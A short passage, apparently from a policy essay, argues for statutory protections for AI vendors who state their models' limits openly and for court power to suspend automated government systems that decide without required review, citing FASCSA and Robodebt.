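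Vendors also need some protection, because they won't keep their limits for long if the government can punish them for it. Congress could adopt Henderson's reading of FASCSA and require evidence of sabotage or deception before an agency excludes a supplier as a security risk. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs and require a vendor to disclose every known refusal before the sale, but it couldn't use the supply chain statute against a company for stating its limits openly.

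A later legislature could repeal all of this, but only by a public vote, which is harder than replacing a memo. Officials might also ignore the law, as they did in Robodebt, where rulings on individual debts didn't stop the scheme. A statute on oversight should therefore let a court suspend the system for everyone once a claimant has shown that it makes decisions without the required review.
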